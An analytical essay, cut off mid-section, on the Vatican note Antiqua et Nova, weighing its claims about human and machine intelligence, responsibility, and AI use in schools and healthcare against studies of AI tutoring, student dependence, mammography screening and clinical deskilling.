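# Antiqua et Nova on AI in education, healthcare and the search for truth

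## The note and the reasoning behind its practical advice

*Antiqua et Nova* is a Vatican note on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence. Two Vatican departments issued it on 28 January 2025: the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, which oversees Catholic teaching, and the Dicastery for Culture and Education. The title is Latin for "old and new" and alludes to a verse in Matthew's Gospel. The first 48 of the note's 117 numbered paragraphs explain what intelligence is and who is responsible for what machines do. Most of the rest apply that account to ten areas of life, including healthcare, education, misinformation and privacy.

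Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández and Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça signed the note as heads of the two dicasteries, together with their secretaries, Armando Matteo and Paul Tighe. Pope Francis had approved it on 14 January and ordered its publication. Catholic World Report's *AI, the Technocratic Paradigm, and Integral Human Fulfillment* describes it as a joint work of the dicasteries with "general papal approval". It is not a papal document in the full sense, nor is it a statement of the personal opinions of Fernández, whose name comes first.

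*Antiqua et Nova* first addresses "those entrusted with transmitting the faith", meaning parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, and then anyone who thinks technology should serve people and the common good (5). The doctrinal office usually publishes notes to correct an error or reaffirm a disputed teaching, but the commentary *AI and the Vatican* points out that this one is meant to help believers and non-believers understand what AI is and how to use it well. The note presents its practical sections as observations that illustrate the earlier arguments and do not exhaust the subject (49). For a Catholic, doubting a prediction about classrooms or clinics is therefore different from doubting that every person has equal worth.

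Francis had already given much of the advice. *AI and the Vatican* lists three major speeches from 2024: a message for the World Day of Peace, another for the World Day of Social Communications, and an address to the G7 leaders in June. More of the advice comes from talks in 2019, 2020 and 2023. The note often borrows from him word for word. The remark that the word "intelligence" can mislead when applied to AI (35) comes from the communications message, and the contrast between a machine's technical choice and a human decision of the heart (46) comes from the G7 address. For the philosophy behind the advice, the dicasteries refer readers to *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 book by a research group within the culture dicastery.

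*Antiqua et Nova* also adopts the "technocratic paradigm", Francis's name for treating every problem as technical and letting efficiency decide, which he set out in *Laudato si'*, his 2015 letter on the environment. Catholic World Report traces the idea to Romano Guardini, the priest and thinker on whom the future pope began a doctorate in 1986. Guardini feared that people would treat whatever is possible as permissible. Thomas Banchoff, who directs a centre on religion and world affairs at Georgetown University, recalls in Commonweal that Pius XII had already attacked a "technological spirit" in his 1953 Christmas address.

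The note names this paradigm in four of its 117 paragraphs, and the dicasteries begin by encouraging science and technology as a form of collaboration with God (2). Catholic World Report seems too gloomy in treating the paradigm as the key to the whole note and reading the note as a warning of something close to catastrophe.

### From intelligence to responsibility

The argument starts from the word "intelligence". John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field, wanted to make machines behave in ways people would call intelligent in a human being. Alan Turing's test also relies on behaviour, since a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The two Vatican dicasteries call this a functional view of intelligence (10–12), which judges intelligence by the tasks a system performs, however it performs them. They grant that AI outdoes people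 at some of those tasks (9) and accept the functional view as a description of AI, but they deny that it describes people.

The dicasteries' own account of human intelligence draws on Thomas Aquinas, whose feast day is the note's date. Aquinas distinguished *ratio*, step-by-step reasoning, from *intellectus*, the direct grasp of truth that precedes and supports any argument (14). Roughly, AI imitates *ratio* and lacks *intellectus*, though the dicasteries do not say this so directly. Human intelligence is also embodied. A child learns through the senses, emotions and other people, and all of this becomes part of one life history, whereas a model learns from data that include records of other people's experience (31). People think with and through one another (18), and they want the truth even when it is of no use to them (21, 29). The dicasteries cite what a person learns from an illness,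 an embrace of reconciliation or a sunset as everyday examples of what no device can match (33).

In paragraph 34, the dicasteries turn to ethics and warn that people who treat human and machine intelligence as much the same thing risk valuing one another by the work they can do. In the note, human dignity is the worth every person has because God created him or her in his image, so an unborn child or an unconscious patient has as much of it as anyone. Distinguishing human from machine intelligence therefore protects those who would fare worst if judged by what they can do. The warning is also a prediction about attitudes that researchers could test, but the dicasteries offer no evidence for it.

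Antiqua et Nova bases its account of responsibility on the same picture. Only a human being is a moral agent, because only a human being acts freely, listens to a conscience and accepts the consequences (39). Even experts struggle to reconstruct how a very deep neural network reached its result, so when harm follows it is hard to say who caused it (44). The dicasteries therefore place ultimate responsibility on the people who make decisions using AI, and they call for accountability at each stage of the process (44). Users share responsibility with developers, and someone who hands a task to AI and follows the result is responsible for the power he or she delegated (46). Writing in the Vatican's newspaper, Andrea Tornielli (2025), in *AI*, also reads the note as leaving moral responsibility with those who design the machine and those who use it.

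This rule makes clear that responsibility never rests with the machine, but a court or a school board cannot tell from it which human is responsible. The dicasteries concede that human control may shrink as systems learn more independently (45), but they do not work out how that affects blame. It is hard to blame a person who could neither foresee nor stop what a system did. Alexander Filipović, who teaches social ethics at the University of Vienna, makes a related complaint in *Antiqua et nova*, a May 2025 essay that shares the note's title. He finds the practical sections clear, but he misses any account of how to turn ethics into design, or of what anyone should do about the few companies whose power the dicasteries deplore (53). The dicasteries do call for regulation in several places, but they say little about its content.

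Antiqua et Nova proposes judging each use of AI by its ends, its means, and the overall vision of the human person that its makers and owners have built into it (41–42). For example, software that tracks warehouse staff minute by minute may have a decent end, higher productivity. Its means, automated surveillance, are harder to defend, and its vision of the worker is close to the "cog in a machine" that the dicasteries reject in their section on labour. The last test sets the note apart from ordinary risk assessment, since a system could pass every check for accuracy and bias and still fail it. It is also the hardest to apply, because two honest people can see different visions in the same product.

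### Support or replacement

In practice the dicasteries mostly use a simpler rule, and it recurs with small changes of wording:

- AI may help people form genuine connections with each other, but it should not stand in for relationships with people or with God (63).
- At work it "should assist, not replace, human judgment" (70).
- In medicine it may strengthen the tie between patients and those who treat them. It may not take that tie's place, and treatment decisions stay with people (72–74).
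- In schools it can be valuable inside an existing relationship between teacher and student (80).
- In general it should complement human intelligence rather than replace its richness (112).

The rule treats two separate concerns as one. The first is about relationships, because a sick or lonely person needs company and a machine can only simulate it. The second is about judgment, because someone must be accountable for a decision and a machine cannot be. A person can meet one concern without meeting the other. A doctor might sit with a patient for an hour and then follow a program's recommendation without thinking, while a careful official might weigh every case personally without meeting the people concerned. Evidence that AI gives excellent answers doesn't directly address either concern, though it does mean that more is lost by insisting on a human.

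The rule also assumes that there is a human relationship to support, and often there isn't one. *Antiqua et Nova* acknowledges this when it mentions isolated patients (72) and places where educational resources are scarce (80) as cases where AI could do good. But it never says what to do when AI is the only help available.

### How much depends on what AI can do

Antiqua et Nova describes most AI systems as "narrow", built for specific, limited functions such as translating, predicting the path of a storm or answering questions (8). It treats general AI as something researchers aspire to (9). That description is now out of date, since by late 2026 a single model can translate, write software, prove new theorems and carry out long tasks as an agent.

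This does little damage to Antiqua et Nova, which for the most part does not argue from the weakness of AI to the uniqueness of people. According to footnote 10, a future general AI would remain functional in nature even if it "were to appear truly intelligent". The note's claims about equal human worth, about who can be a moral agent, and about the wrong of passing off a machine as a person (62) therefore do not depend on how well AI performs. No benchmark could refute them, and no failure of AI counts as evidence for them.

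Other conclusions do depend on the technology. The warnings about fabricated and biased output (84, 86) would become less pressing if developers reduced the errors, and the worry about opaque neural networks would ease if researchers learned to interpret them. The fear that people will lose skills by relying on AI (81) is about the users, and progress may make this problem worse because more reliable AI gives them less reason to practise.

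The dicasteries waver on whether some of AI's limits are permanent. They write in paragraph 32 that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment or establish authentic relationships, which suggests that a later system might. Paragraph 61 says, without that qualification, that no AI application can genuinely experience empathy. Banchoff noticed the problem in Commonweal, where he argues that the denial of empathy seems true now but is far from certain to hold in future. The description of AI as "lacking a physical body" (31) is also weaker than it looks, since engineers already put AI into robots. The dicasteries could reply that they mean a living body, which grows up and forms a single nature with a soul (16), but that would make their point a theological one rather than one about engineering.

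### The dispute over the distinction

Mark Graves, who has a doctorate in computer science and a master's degree in theology, takes this point furthest in AI and Faith's *Human, Artificial, and Emergent Intelligence*. He argues that an AI system's hardware, software and interactions with people together give it a kind of embodiment, though not a human one. If intelligence and agency emerge from embodied systems as they interact with the world, then the dicasteries cannot dismiss an AI system's agency as morally irrelevant just because the system is not biological. Graves adds that AI passes bar and medical exams and already acts autonomously, so it needs moral guidance of its own.

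This objection is stronger than Graves makes it. People infer another person's inner grasp of truth from what that person says and does, because they cannot observe it directly. If footnote 10 rules out in advance that any behaviour by a machine could count as evidence of such a grasp, then the dicasteries apply a different standard to machines than to humans, and they need to justify the difference.

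Banchoff supplies the best reply. He divides the dicasteries' case into three parts: intelligence includes willing and loving as well as calculating, it is embodied, and it is relational. He then places the burden of proof on those who disagree. He calls it an "article of faith" that physical operations in the brain alone produce the mind, and says the same of the belief that enough computation would make a machine conscious. Until someone shows otherwise, he argues, the Christian claim that consciousness and free will set people apart fits the best scientific evidence. But he allows that the gulf between people and machines might close if scientists some day explained both in material terms and reproduced them in machines. That is a bigger concession than anything in footnote 10. His reply also leaves the question unresolved, since both sides' views are compatible with the evidence.

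Some defenders use a weaker argument. The National Catholic Register's *Ancient and New Wisdom on AI, One Year After 'Antiqua et Nova'* (2026) supports an essential difference between human intelligence and AI partly by citing the psychiatrist Ralph Lewis, who observes that current systems cannot continually absorb new information into what they have learned. An essential difference should not depend on this, because it is a limit of present engineering.

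Two other critics think the note separates humans and machines too sharply. Filipović argues that people have never approached truth without tools, and that if relationships shape a person's understanding, as the dicasteries insist, then relationships with machines must shape it too. This argument is persuasive, and the dicasteries could accept most of it without giving up much. The theologian and religious sister Ilia Delio (2025) goes further in *Too little, too late*. She sees technology as part of evolution and intelligence as a spectrum, and she thinks the split between human and machine risks "categorical fundamentalism", the assumption that today's categories capture every possible form of mind. She may be right about the categories, but even if intelligence is a spectrum, people still have to decide who should answer for a wrong diagnosis or a false accusation.

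Graves and the note disagree less about responsibility than about metaphysics. Graves wants developers to build moral awareness into AI, but he still wants to hold humanity responsible for the future it creates. A company can train a model to behave well and remain answerable when it behaves badly. The responsibility rule therefore holds even if Graves is right about emergence, at least until people have a workable way to hold a machine accountable.

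Sixteen months after the note, Francis's successor, Pope Leo XIV, signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He chose to sign it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the letter with which Leo XIII launched modern Catholic social teaching. The Vatican published it on 25 May, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). An encyclical is a pope's own teaching letter, so it carries more authority than a note from two of his departments. Its general account of AI (97–107) builds on earlier church texts (97). Delio criticized the encyclical too. In Global Sisters Report, she reduces its answer to what it means to be human in the age of AI to one word, "remain", and calls that too small for the tradition and for the moment.

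## Teaching and the formation of students

Antiqua et Nova bases its advice on schools on the purpose of education. It quotes the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's bishops that ended in 1965, which said that education should prepare people for their "final end", which for Christians is life with God, and for the good of society (77). A school therefore has to develop students' character, relationships and faith as well as their knowledge, which Catholics call integral formation. The document also quotes Pope Francis, who said that those who think educating means filling heads with ideas are educating "automatons" (78).

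No exam can measure whether a school has succeeded at that, but researchers can check some of the dicasteries' claims about how students learn, which are mostly in paragraph 79. The dicasteries write that a teacher's presence motivates students, builds trust and gives them an example to follow, and that physical presence deepens engagement in a way AI cannot replicate. They therefore welcome AI's benefits, including wider access, tailored support and immediate feedback, on the condition that AI is used within an existing relationship between teacher and student (80).

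### What a teacher's presence adds

A good AI tutor can already match a human teacher over a short period, if the aim is only a better test score. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, tested one with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student had one lesson in class and one with the AI tutor, with tests before and after. The class was a strong comparison because students worked on problems together and got feedback from the lecturer. Tests straight after the lessons still showed that students learned roughly twice as much with the AI tutor. *Scientific Reports* published the trial in 2025.

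In *StudentBench* (2026), researchers compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. They judged the gains from AI and human tutors equivalent, meaning that any difference was smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). A gain of that size would lift an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. This margin is generous compared with the median effect of 0.10 standard deviations across 747 trials of educational programmes, which Contractor and Reyes (2026) cite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. Human tutors could therefore still be better by an amount that schools would care about.

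Neither result refutes paragraph 79. People preparing for the GRE or taking physics at Harvard mostly want to learn already, and test scores don't measure trust or character. At Harvard, a teacher had also done much of the work behind the AI tutor. KQED reports that Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he had prepared for class, and that he does not think it should replace professors.

The claim about engagement has better support. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy, for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly chose which grades would use it in remedial mathematics sessions, where a teacher leads a group of roughly four to eight pupils. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they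 made a mistake, which limited how much it could help. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what Khan Academy practice produces without AI.

These pupils had a teacher in the room, as the dicasteries want, so a teacher's presence alone does not ensure that pupils use an AI tutor well. Researchers quoted in Chalkbeat's *Do kids actually use AI tutors* suggest that human attention may be the key ingredient of personalized learning. They may be right, but Oreopoulos and Low cite a reading programme in American elementary schools in which human tutors got children to use the software more but did not raise their achievement.

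### Dependence, and answers without thought

The dicasteries worry that heavy use of AI will make students more reliant on technology and less able to work independently (81). They also complain that many systems "merely provide answers" instead of prompting students to find answers or write text themselves (82). In footnote 152 they quote 2023 guidance from UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, on whether people can hand basic thinking to AI and concentrate on higher-order skills. UNESCO noted that some experts call it "writing without thinking" when a person starts from an outline produced by AI. Students often discover what they think by working out the structure of an essay, so a student who skips that step may hand in a good essay and understand little of it.

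Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known test of this in Turkey and reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which the journal *PNAS* published in 2025. According to Dolan's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (2026), nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised without AI, a second used an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, and a third used a version that gave hints written by teachers and withheld the solutions. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI.

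KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils with no AI, but scored 17% worse on the exam. Those with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems and did no better or worse on the exam. Contractor and Reyes put the exam losses at 0.19 standard deviations for the ordinary chatbot and 0.01 for the tutoring version. The tutoring version therefore prevented the harm, but despite their success in practice, its users learned no more than pupils who worked alone.

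Four sessions are too few to show much about lasting dependence. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. It compared changes in results between students who had started using AI and students who had not yet started. Homework scores rose by 18%, and homework time fell from 64 minutes to 45, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. Scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Entrance-exam scores fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

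This is the best support for paragraph 81, though it is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Students chose when to start using AI and reported their own use, and some may have turned to it because they were already losing interest in school. Still, the pattern in the data points to outsourcing. The losses fell mainly on the 80% or so of AI users who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it. Students who used AI but worked about as long as before lost little. According to FutureEd, the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* found changes only in problems that are easy to hand to AI, and none when someone was supervising.

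Contractor and Reyes, on the other hand, found that an ordinary chatbot helped. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in Vermont, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, and let a randomly chosen group use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, and a week later it was still 3.9 points ahead.

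The gains lasted for students who had asked AI to explain things but faded for those who had let it write. Graders scored the first essays of students who delegated the writing 1.5 standard deviations higher than those of students without AI. A week later, writing unaided, the students who had delegated did slightly worse than the group without AI. This is the result one would expect from "writing without thinking". It is weak evidence by itself, because Contractor and Reyes's percentages imply that only about seven students delegated the writing, and those students had chosen to work that way.

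The design of the tool therefore explains only part of the harm, and AI itself does not explain it. Bastani and colleagues removed the harm by changing how the chatbot responded. Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments in which researchers steered learners towards different uses of the same tool. In four, steering students to do more of the work themselves raised later scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. But pupils in Tennessee mostly ignored a carefully designed tutor, and students at Middlebury learned from a chatbot with no special design.

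Whether the student still does the thinking is the explanation that best fits all these results. At Middlebury, students had a fixed amount of time and knew a test was coming, so they gained little by rushing, whereas a Chinese teenager doing homework could finish early. The dicasteries are right to separate systems that build critical thinking from systems that give answers, but they look for the difference mainly in the software. It depends at least as much on the assignment and on who is watching. Teachers therefore also have the practical job of setting work that students gain nothing by handing to a machine, which paragraph 79 leaves out.

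### Invented content and the idea of a teacher

Students may also trust biased or fabricated information (84). Hallucinations are especially hard for learners to catch because they do not yet know the subject. Contractor and Reyes had graders score each essay for accuracy. Students who could use AI did somewhat better on average, both at the time and a week later, though neither difference was statistically significant at the usual level. But the topics, such as gene editing and carbon capture, are well documented, and every student had a sound introductory text. Errors could do much more damage in local history or in a language that AI handles badly.

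Paragraph 84 also includes Francis's warning that AI may strengthen "a dominant culture's advantage". At Middlebury, essays by students with access to AI were no more alike than essays by students without it. That is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about uniformity, but it doesn't show whose worldview the essays assumed.

The dicasteries' worry about younger children is harder to test. They fear that a child used to chatbots will treat human relationships as transactions too, and will see teachers as "mere dispensers of information" instead of mentors (60). There is some evidence that pupils treat chatbots this way. Most of the messages that Tennessee pupils sent to Khanmigo were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. But bored pupils probably treat most software that way, and these trials offer no evidence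 that the habit spreads to people. If AI takes over routine explanations, pupils may instead go to teachers more for encouragement and advice. Researchers could ask pupils what they want from their teachers before and after a year of AI tutoring.

### One essay under the transparency rule

The dicasteries expect people to draw clearer lines between proper and improper uses of AI over time. In the meantime, they say AI use "should always be transparent and never misrepresented" (84), a rule schools could adopt immediately. Earlier in the document, they call it immoral to use AI to deceive in education (62).

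Suppose a seventeen-year-old has to write 500 words on why carbon capture has spread so slowly. If she hands in a chatbot's essay as her own, she breaks the disclosure rule. If she admits that the chatbot wrote it, she keeps the rule but still learns almost nothing, so her teacher needs the argument of paragraph 82 to object. If she asks the chatbot to explain the costs, then closes it and writes the essay herself, she has used AI well, and a short note at the end would satisfy the rule. Cases in between are harder, such as when the chatbot suggests the outline and she writes every sentence. Antiqua et Nova doesn't specify how much help she must declare, so her teacher has to decide before she starts.

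A teacher also can't rely on software to enforce the rule, because our seventeen-year-old could be completely honest and still come under suspicion. The detector that Contractor and Reyes used flagged 6.6% of the text from students who were not allowed AI. They think this reflects some mix of cheating, false alarms and students whose own style resembles AI's. The detector flagged 21.3% of the text from students who had used AI mainly for explanations.

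The dicasteries' rule that nobody should misrepresent AI as a person (62) also applies to schools. Oreopoulos and Low describe a British trial in which pupils chatted with a tutor they believed to be human, while AI drafted the messages and a human expert checked each one before sending it. The pupils did at least as well as those with human tutors alone. For the dicasteries, good results would not excuse hiding the AI's role. The organizers could answer that a person approved every message, but they could also have told the pupils that AI was drafting them.

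### Pupils who have no teacher

Insisting that a teacher be present is easy in a country with enough teachers. For a child who has none, the alternative to an AI tutor may be no teaching at all, and a condition that rules out the tutor does nothing to protect that child. *Antiqua et Nova* mentions places with scarce resources (80), but this is only a partial answer, because the scarce resource may be the teacher.

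The most relevant trial comes from Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are in short supply, especially in rural areas. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, reports a trial that randomly divided 48 mathematics classrooms with 1,763 pupils into two groups. In one group, teachers used Gemini in two of the four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced each of these lessons, pupils worked in pairs with Gemini, and the teacher then led a discussion. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, with a wide range of uncertainty from almost nothing to nearly half a standard deviation. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests.

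Google and Fab AI say the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's. The dicasteries would welcome that conclusion, but the trial can't establish it because no class used Gemini without a teacher. The trial does support a middle course that paragraph 80 allows, in which AI helps teachers who have little training or support. Teachers said that Gemini had expanded their knowledge and shown them new ways to teach familiar topics. Oreopoulos and Low also cite a trial in eleven Ghanaian schools, where two sessions a week with a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, alongside regular schooling, raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations.

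For a child with no teacher, it seems better to read the condition in paragraph 80 as a description of the best arrangement than as a requirement. The dicasteries could accept that without changing their view of what education is for. They would have good reason to add that a government must not treat the software as a substitute for hiring teachers. The pupils in Sierra Leone who started out strongest in mathematics gained the most, so the children furthest behind may most need a person to help them use the software.

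### What Leo XIV adds

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV keeps the aim of integral formation and is more specific about who should do what (139–147). He wants schools and families to teach children both how to use AI and when not to. The experiments support him, because students are poor judges of what AI does for them. At Middlebury, students who had not been allowed AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, when the real gain was 3.9. Those who had been allowed it guessed 3.0, so some supervised experience may teach students how much AI helps better than a lecture would.

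Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's commission on AI, took up the same theme on 23 November 2026 at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome. According to Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of ‘new forms of slavery’ in AI age*, he spoke of forming young people in love for truth, intellectual humility and a desire for peace. The first two are important in ordinary schoolwork, because students need some humility to suspect that a fluent answer hasn't made them understand the subject, and some love of truth to go back and check.

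Leo also asks for age limits, for protection against online sexual exploitation and violence, and for companies to answer for their services so that parents don't carry the whole burden. Catholic World Report's *When to say ‘no’ to AI in the classroom and at home* notes that he speaks well of legislation in countries such as Australia, France and Spain. His requests are a real advance, because the dicasteries had said little about what regulation should contain. The learning experiments offer only limited support for age limits. Strömberg and colleagues found especially large losses among younger students, but also among high achievers and boys, and the Sierra Leonean pupils who gained from Gemini were as young as 13. A limit on unsupervised chatbots would fit those results better than a ban on AI in lessons.

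Leo wants schools to retrain teachers and revise curricula, because many school systems cannot keep up and AI is making older courses obsolete. Retraining need not take long to be useful. The teachers in Sierra Leone had five to six hours of training in a single day before they began planning their own lessons with Gemini. Revising the curriculum will be harder, since someone has to decide which skills students must still practise without AI, and neither Leo nor the dicasteries list them.

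## Patient care and the doctor's responsibility

Antiqua et Nova is stricter about AI in medicine than in schools. The dicasteries attach a condition to its use in the classroom, but they reserve a whole class of hospital decisions for people. They begin with the vocation of healthcare workers, who share in God's healing work as "guardians and servants of human life" (71). The model for this vocation is the Good Samaritan, who stopped to help a stranger. By that standard, a nurse who dresses a wound correctly but ignores the patient has done only part of the job.

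The dicasteries hope that AI will help staff diagnose illness, lead to new treatments, bring good care to isolated or marginalized people, and improve relationships between patients and staff (72). They object to machines replacing clinicians because illness is often lonely, and they expect that leaving patients to deal with a machine would make it lonelier (73). They also say that professionals must use all their skill and intelligence for their patients and respect informed consent, so decisions about treatment must stay with people and "never be delegated to AI" (74).

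Researchers could check the prediction about loneliness by following patients over time. A trial can at most show what obeying the ban on delegation would involve. Breast screening is a good case for examining the ban because the evidence is unusually strong.

### Who decides in breast screening

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, which is hard to sustain where radiologists are scarce. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without breast cancer.

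The trial's main measure was how many women were diagnosed with breast cancer between screenings, after a scan that had seemed clear. The rate was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. That difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so they could conclude that AI-supported screening was no worse by that standard, but not that it was better. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

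*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues on the first 80,000 women, explains how the sorting worked. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one, which cut the number of readings by 44%. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more. The radiologists saw the scores, and the researchers told them to recall women with the riskiest 1% of scans for more tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

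A radiologist made the final decision on every scan, so the trial seems to satisfy paragraph 74. But the software determined how much human attention each scan received. Of the 39,996 women in the AI group, 92% had scores from 1 to 9, so one radiologist read their scans instead of two. The scores also influenced the first reader, as the researchers intended. They expected low scores to make radiologists less inclined to raise false alarms and high scores to make them less likely to miss cancers.

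The sorting therefore seems to be a delegated decision, though a limited one. People chose the threshold, tested it, and could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen too far. The radiologists also used their own judgment, recalling only 189 women from the 490 scans that the software placed in the highest-risk group. Of those women, 136 had cancer. Paragraph 74 speaks of decisions about treatment. Choosing between one reader and two can affect treatment, because a woman whose cancer only a second reader would have spotted may start it late, so a literal reading that excludes this choice is convenient but too narrow. It is more sensible to let a hospital delegate the sorting if its staff can check the results and will answer for them.

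Letting software clear low-scoring scans alone would be harder to reconcile with the rule, but a health service short of radiologists will be tempted to do it. Among the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 scans they read. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a similar approach to diabetic eye disease. In a trial with 900 people, software screened for the disease without a specialist checking its reading at the time. It caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. Such screening gives patients who live far from any eye specialist the wider access that paragraph 72 welcomes, but paragraph 74 seems to forbid it if a referral counts as a treatment decision.

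### When the machine judges better

If an AI system judges better than a doctor, giving the doctor the final decision will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, and some patients will die as a result. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors already kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States.

Some evidence suggests that machines can judge better than humans. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares an AI system with human readers on about 116,000 cases from five screening services. The AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. It would also have recalled 6.5% of women instead of 5.5%, and most of the extra recalls would have been false alarms.

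Sánchez also reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues, who gave 50 doctors six written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet doctors gained almost nothing from having access to it. Newer models are much stronger than GPT-4, so the gap may have grown since. But written cases leave out much of the work, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which details belong in the summary.

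A human check on an AI's mistakes is less reliable than it sounds. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The experiment included far more errors than a real product would make, so these figures exaggerate the danger in a clinic. They still make it hard to defend the doctor's final say purely as a safety measure.

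A better reply is that doctors are accountable. A patient can ask a doctor for reasons, complain to a regulator or sue, and the doctor has to accept the consequences. The dicasteries hold that no machine can do this (39). Courts and regulators have begun to face cases involving AI. According to Sánchez, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Meanwhile, doctors may be liable both for following a bad recommendation and for rejecting a good one.

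But accountability doesn't require a doctor to make every judgment. A hospital can answer for software it chose and tested, as it does for its laboratory equipment, and in some cases only the hospital can. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program called the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later evaluation across 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. No individual doctor could have seen this, because doctors see alerts one patient at a time. Holding the doctor at the bedside solely responsible would have been unfair and would not have fixed the program.

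Consent is a stronger argument for the position in Antiqua et Nova. Suppose a program is right that an operation offers a frail man of 85 the best odds of living another two years. He may still prefer to go home, and the program's accuracy has no bearing on whether he should. Someone has to find out what he wants, explain what he would be giving up, and notice if he has agreed only to please his daughter. An AI system could help with the explaining, but the decision belongs to the patient, with advice from a person who can answer for it.

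Consent is much less explicit in screening. The Swedish researchers told women about the trial in their invitation letters and let them opt out, and an ethics authority waived written consent. Only 127 of 80,160 women opted out. That may mean the women were comfortable with AI, or that few people read such letters closely.

Paragraph 74 therefore combines the rule that people must remain responsible with the rule that a person must make each decision. The objection does not undermine the first rule. The second is persuasive when a decision depends on what the patient values, but much less so when the question is whether a shadow on a scan is cancer. The evidence for letting machines settle even factual questions alone is still limited, but if it becomes strong, requiring a doctor's verdict would be hard to reconcile with the duty to protect life in paragraph 71.

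### Doctors who lose practice

Giving doctors the final say is worth little if they have lost the ability to judge. Antiqua et Nova warns that AI can deskill workers (67), but it does not repeat the warning in its section on medicine, where it would have strengthened the case.

The best-known evidence comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues, published in 2025, of colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that in the three months before their centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

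A drop of a fifth within three months is alarming if AI caused it. The study can't establish that, because the researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, and the patients or the workload may have changed between them. It also doesn't show that the loss lasts or would occur in other specialties. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of deskilling among doctors, and he treats the result as an early signal.

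In one randomized trial of colonoscopy, AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% while it was running, so a hospital might conclude that doctors should never work without it. The dicasteries could answer that a doctor who depends on the software can't supply the independent judgment that paragraph 74 requires. The second argument seems stronger as long as hospitals rely on doctors to catch the software's errors. It also implies that hospitals should regularly test how well their doctors perform unaided, as Sánchez proposes.

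The Swedish result may depend on skills that doctors acquired before AI arrived. Of the 16 radiologists in that trial, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read scans alone. Nobody yet knows how well the arrangement will work with radiologists who have always seen a risk score beside the image.

### Empathy, simulated and real

Antiqua et Nova also bases its objection to replacing clinicians on its account of empathy in paragraph 61. It holds that an emotion is more than a facial expression or a suitable phrase, because it expresses a whole person's attitude to life and the world, and depends heavily on the body. Empathy requires understanding what another person is living through while remaining aware that the experience is theirs, and it can include understanding what a silence means. The document says an AI system cannot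 have empathy, even though it can produce empathetic words.

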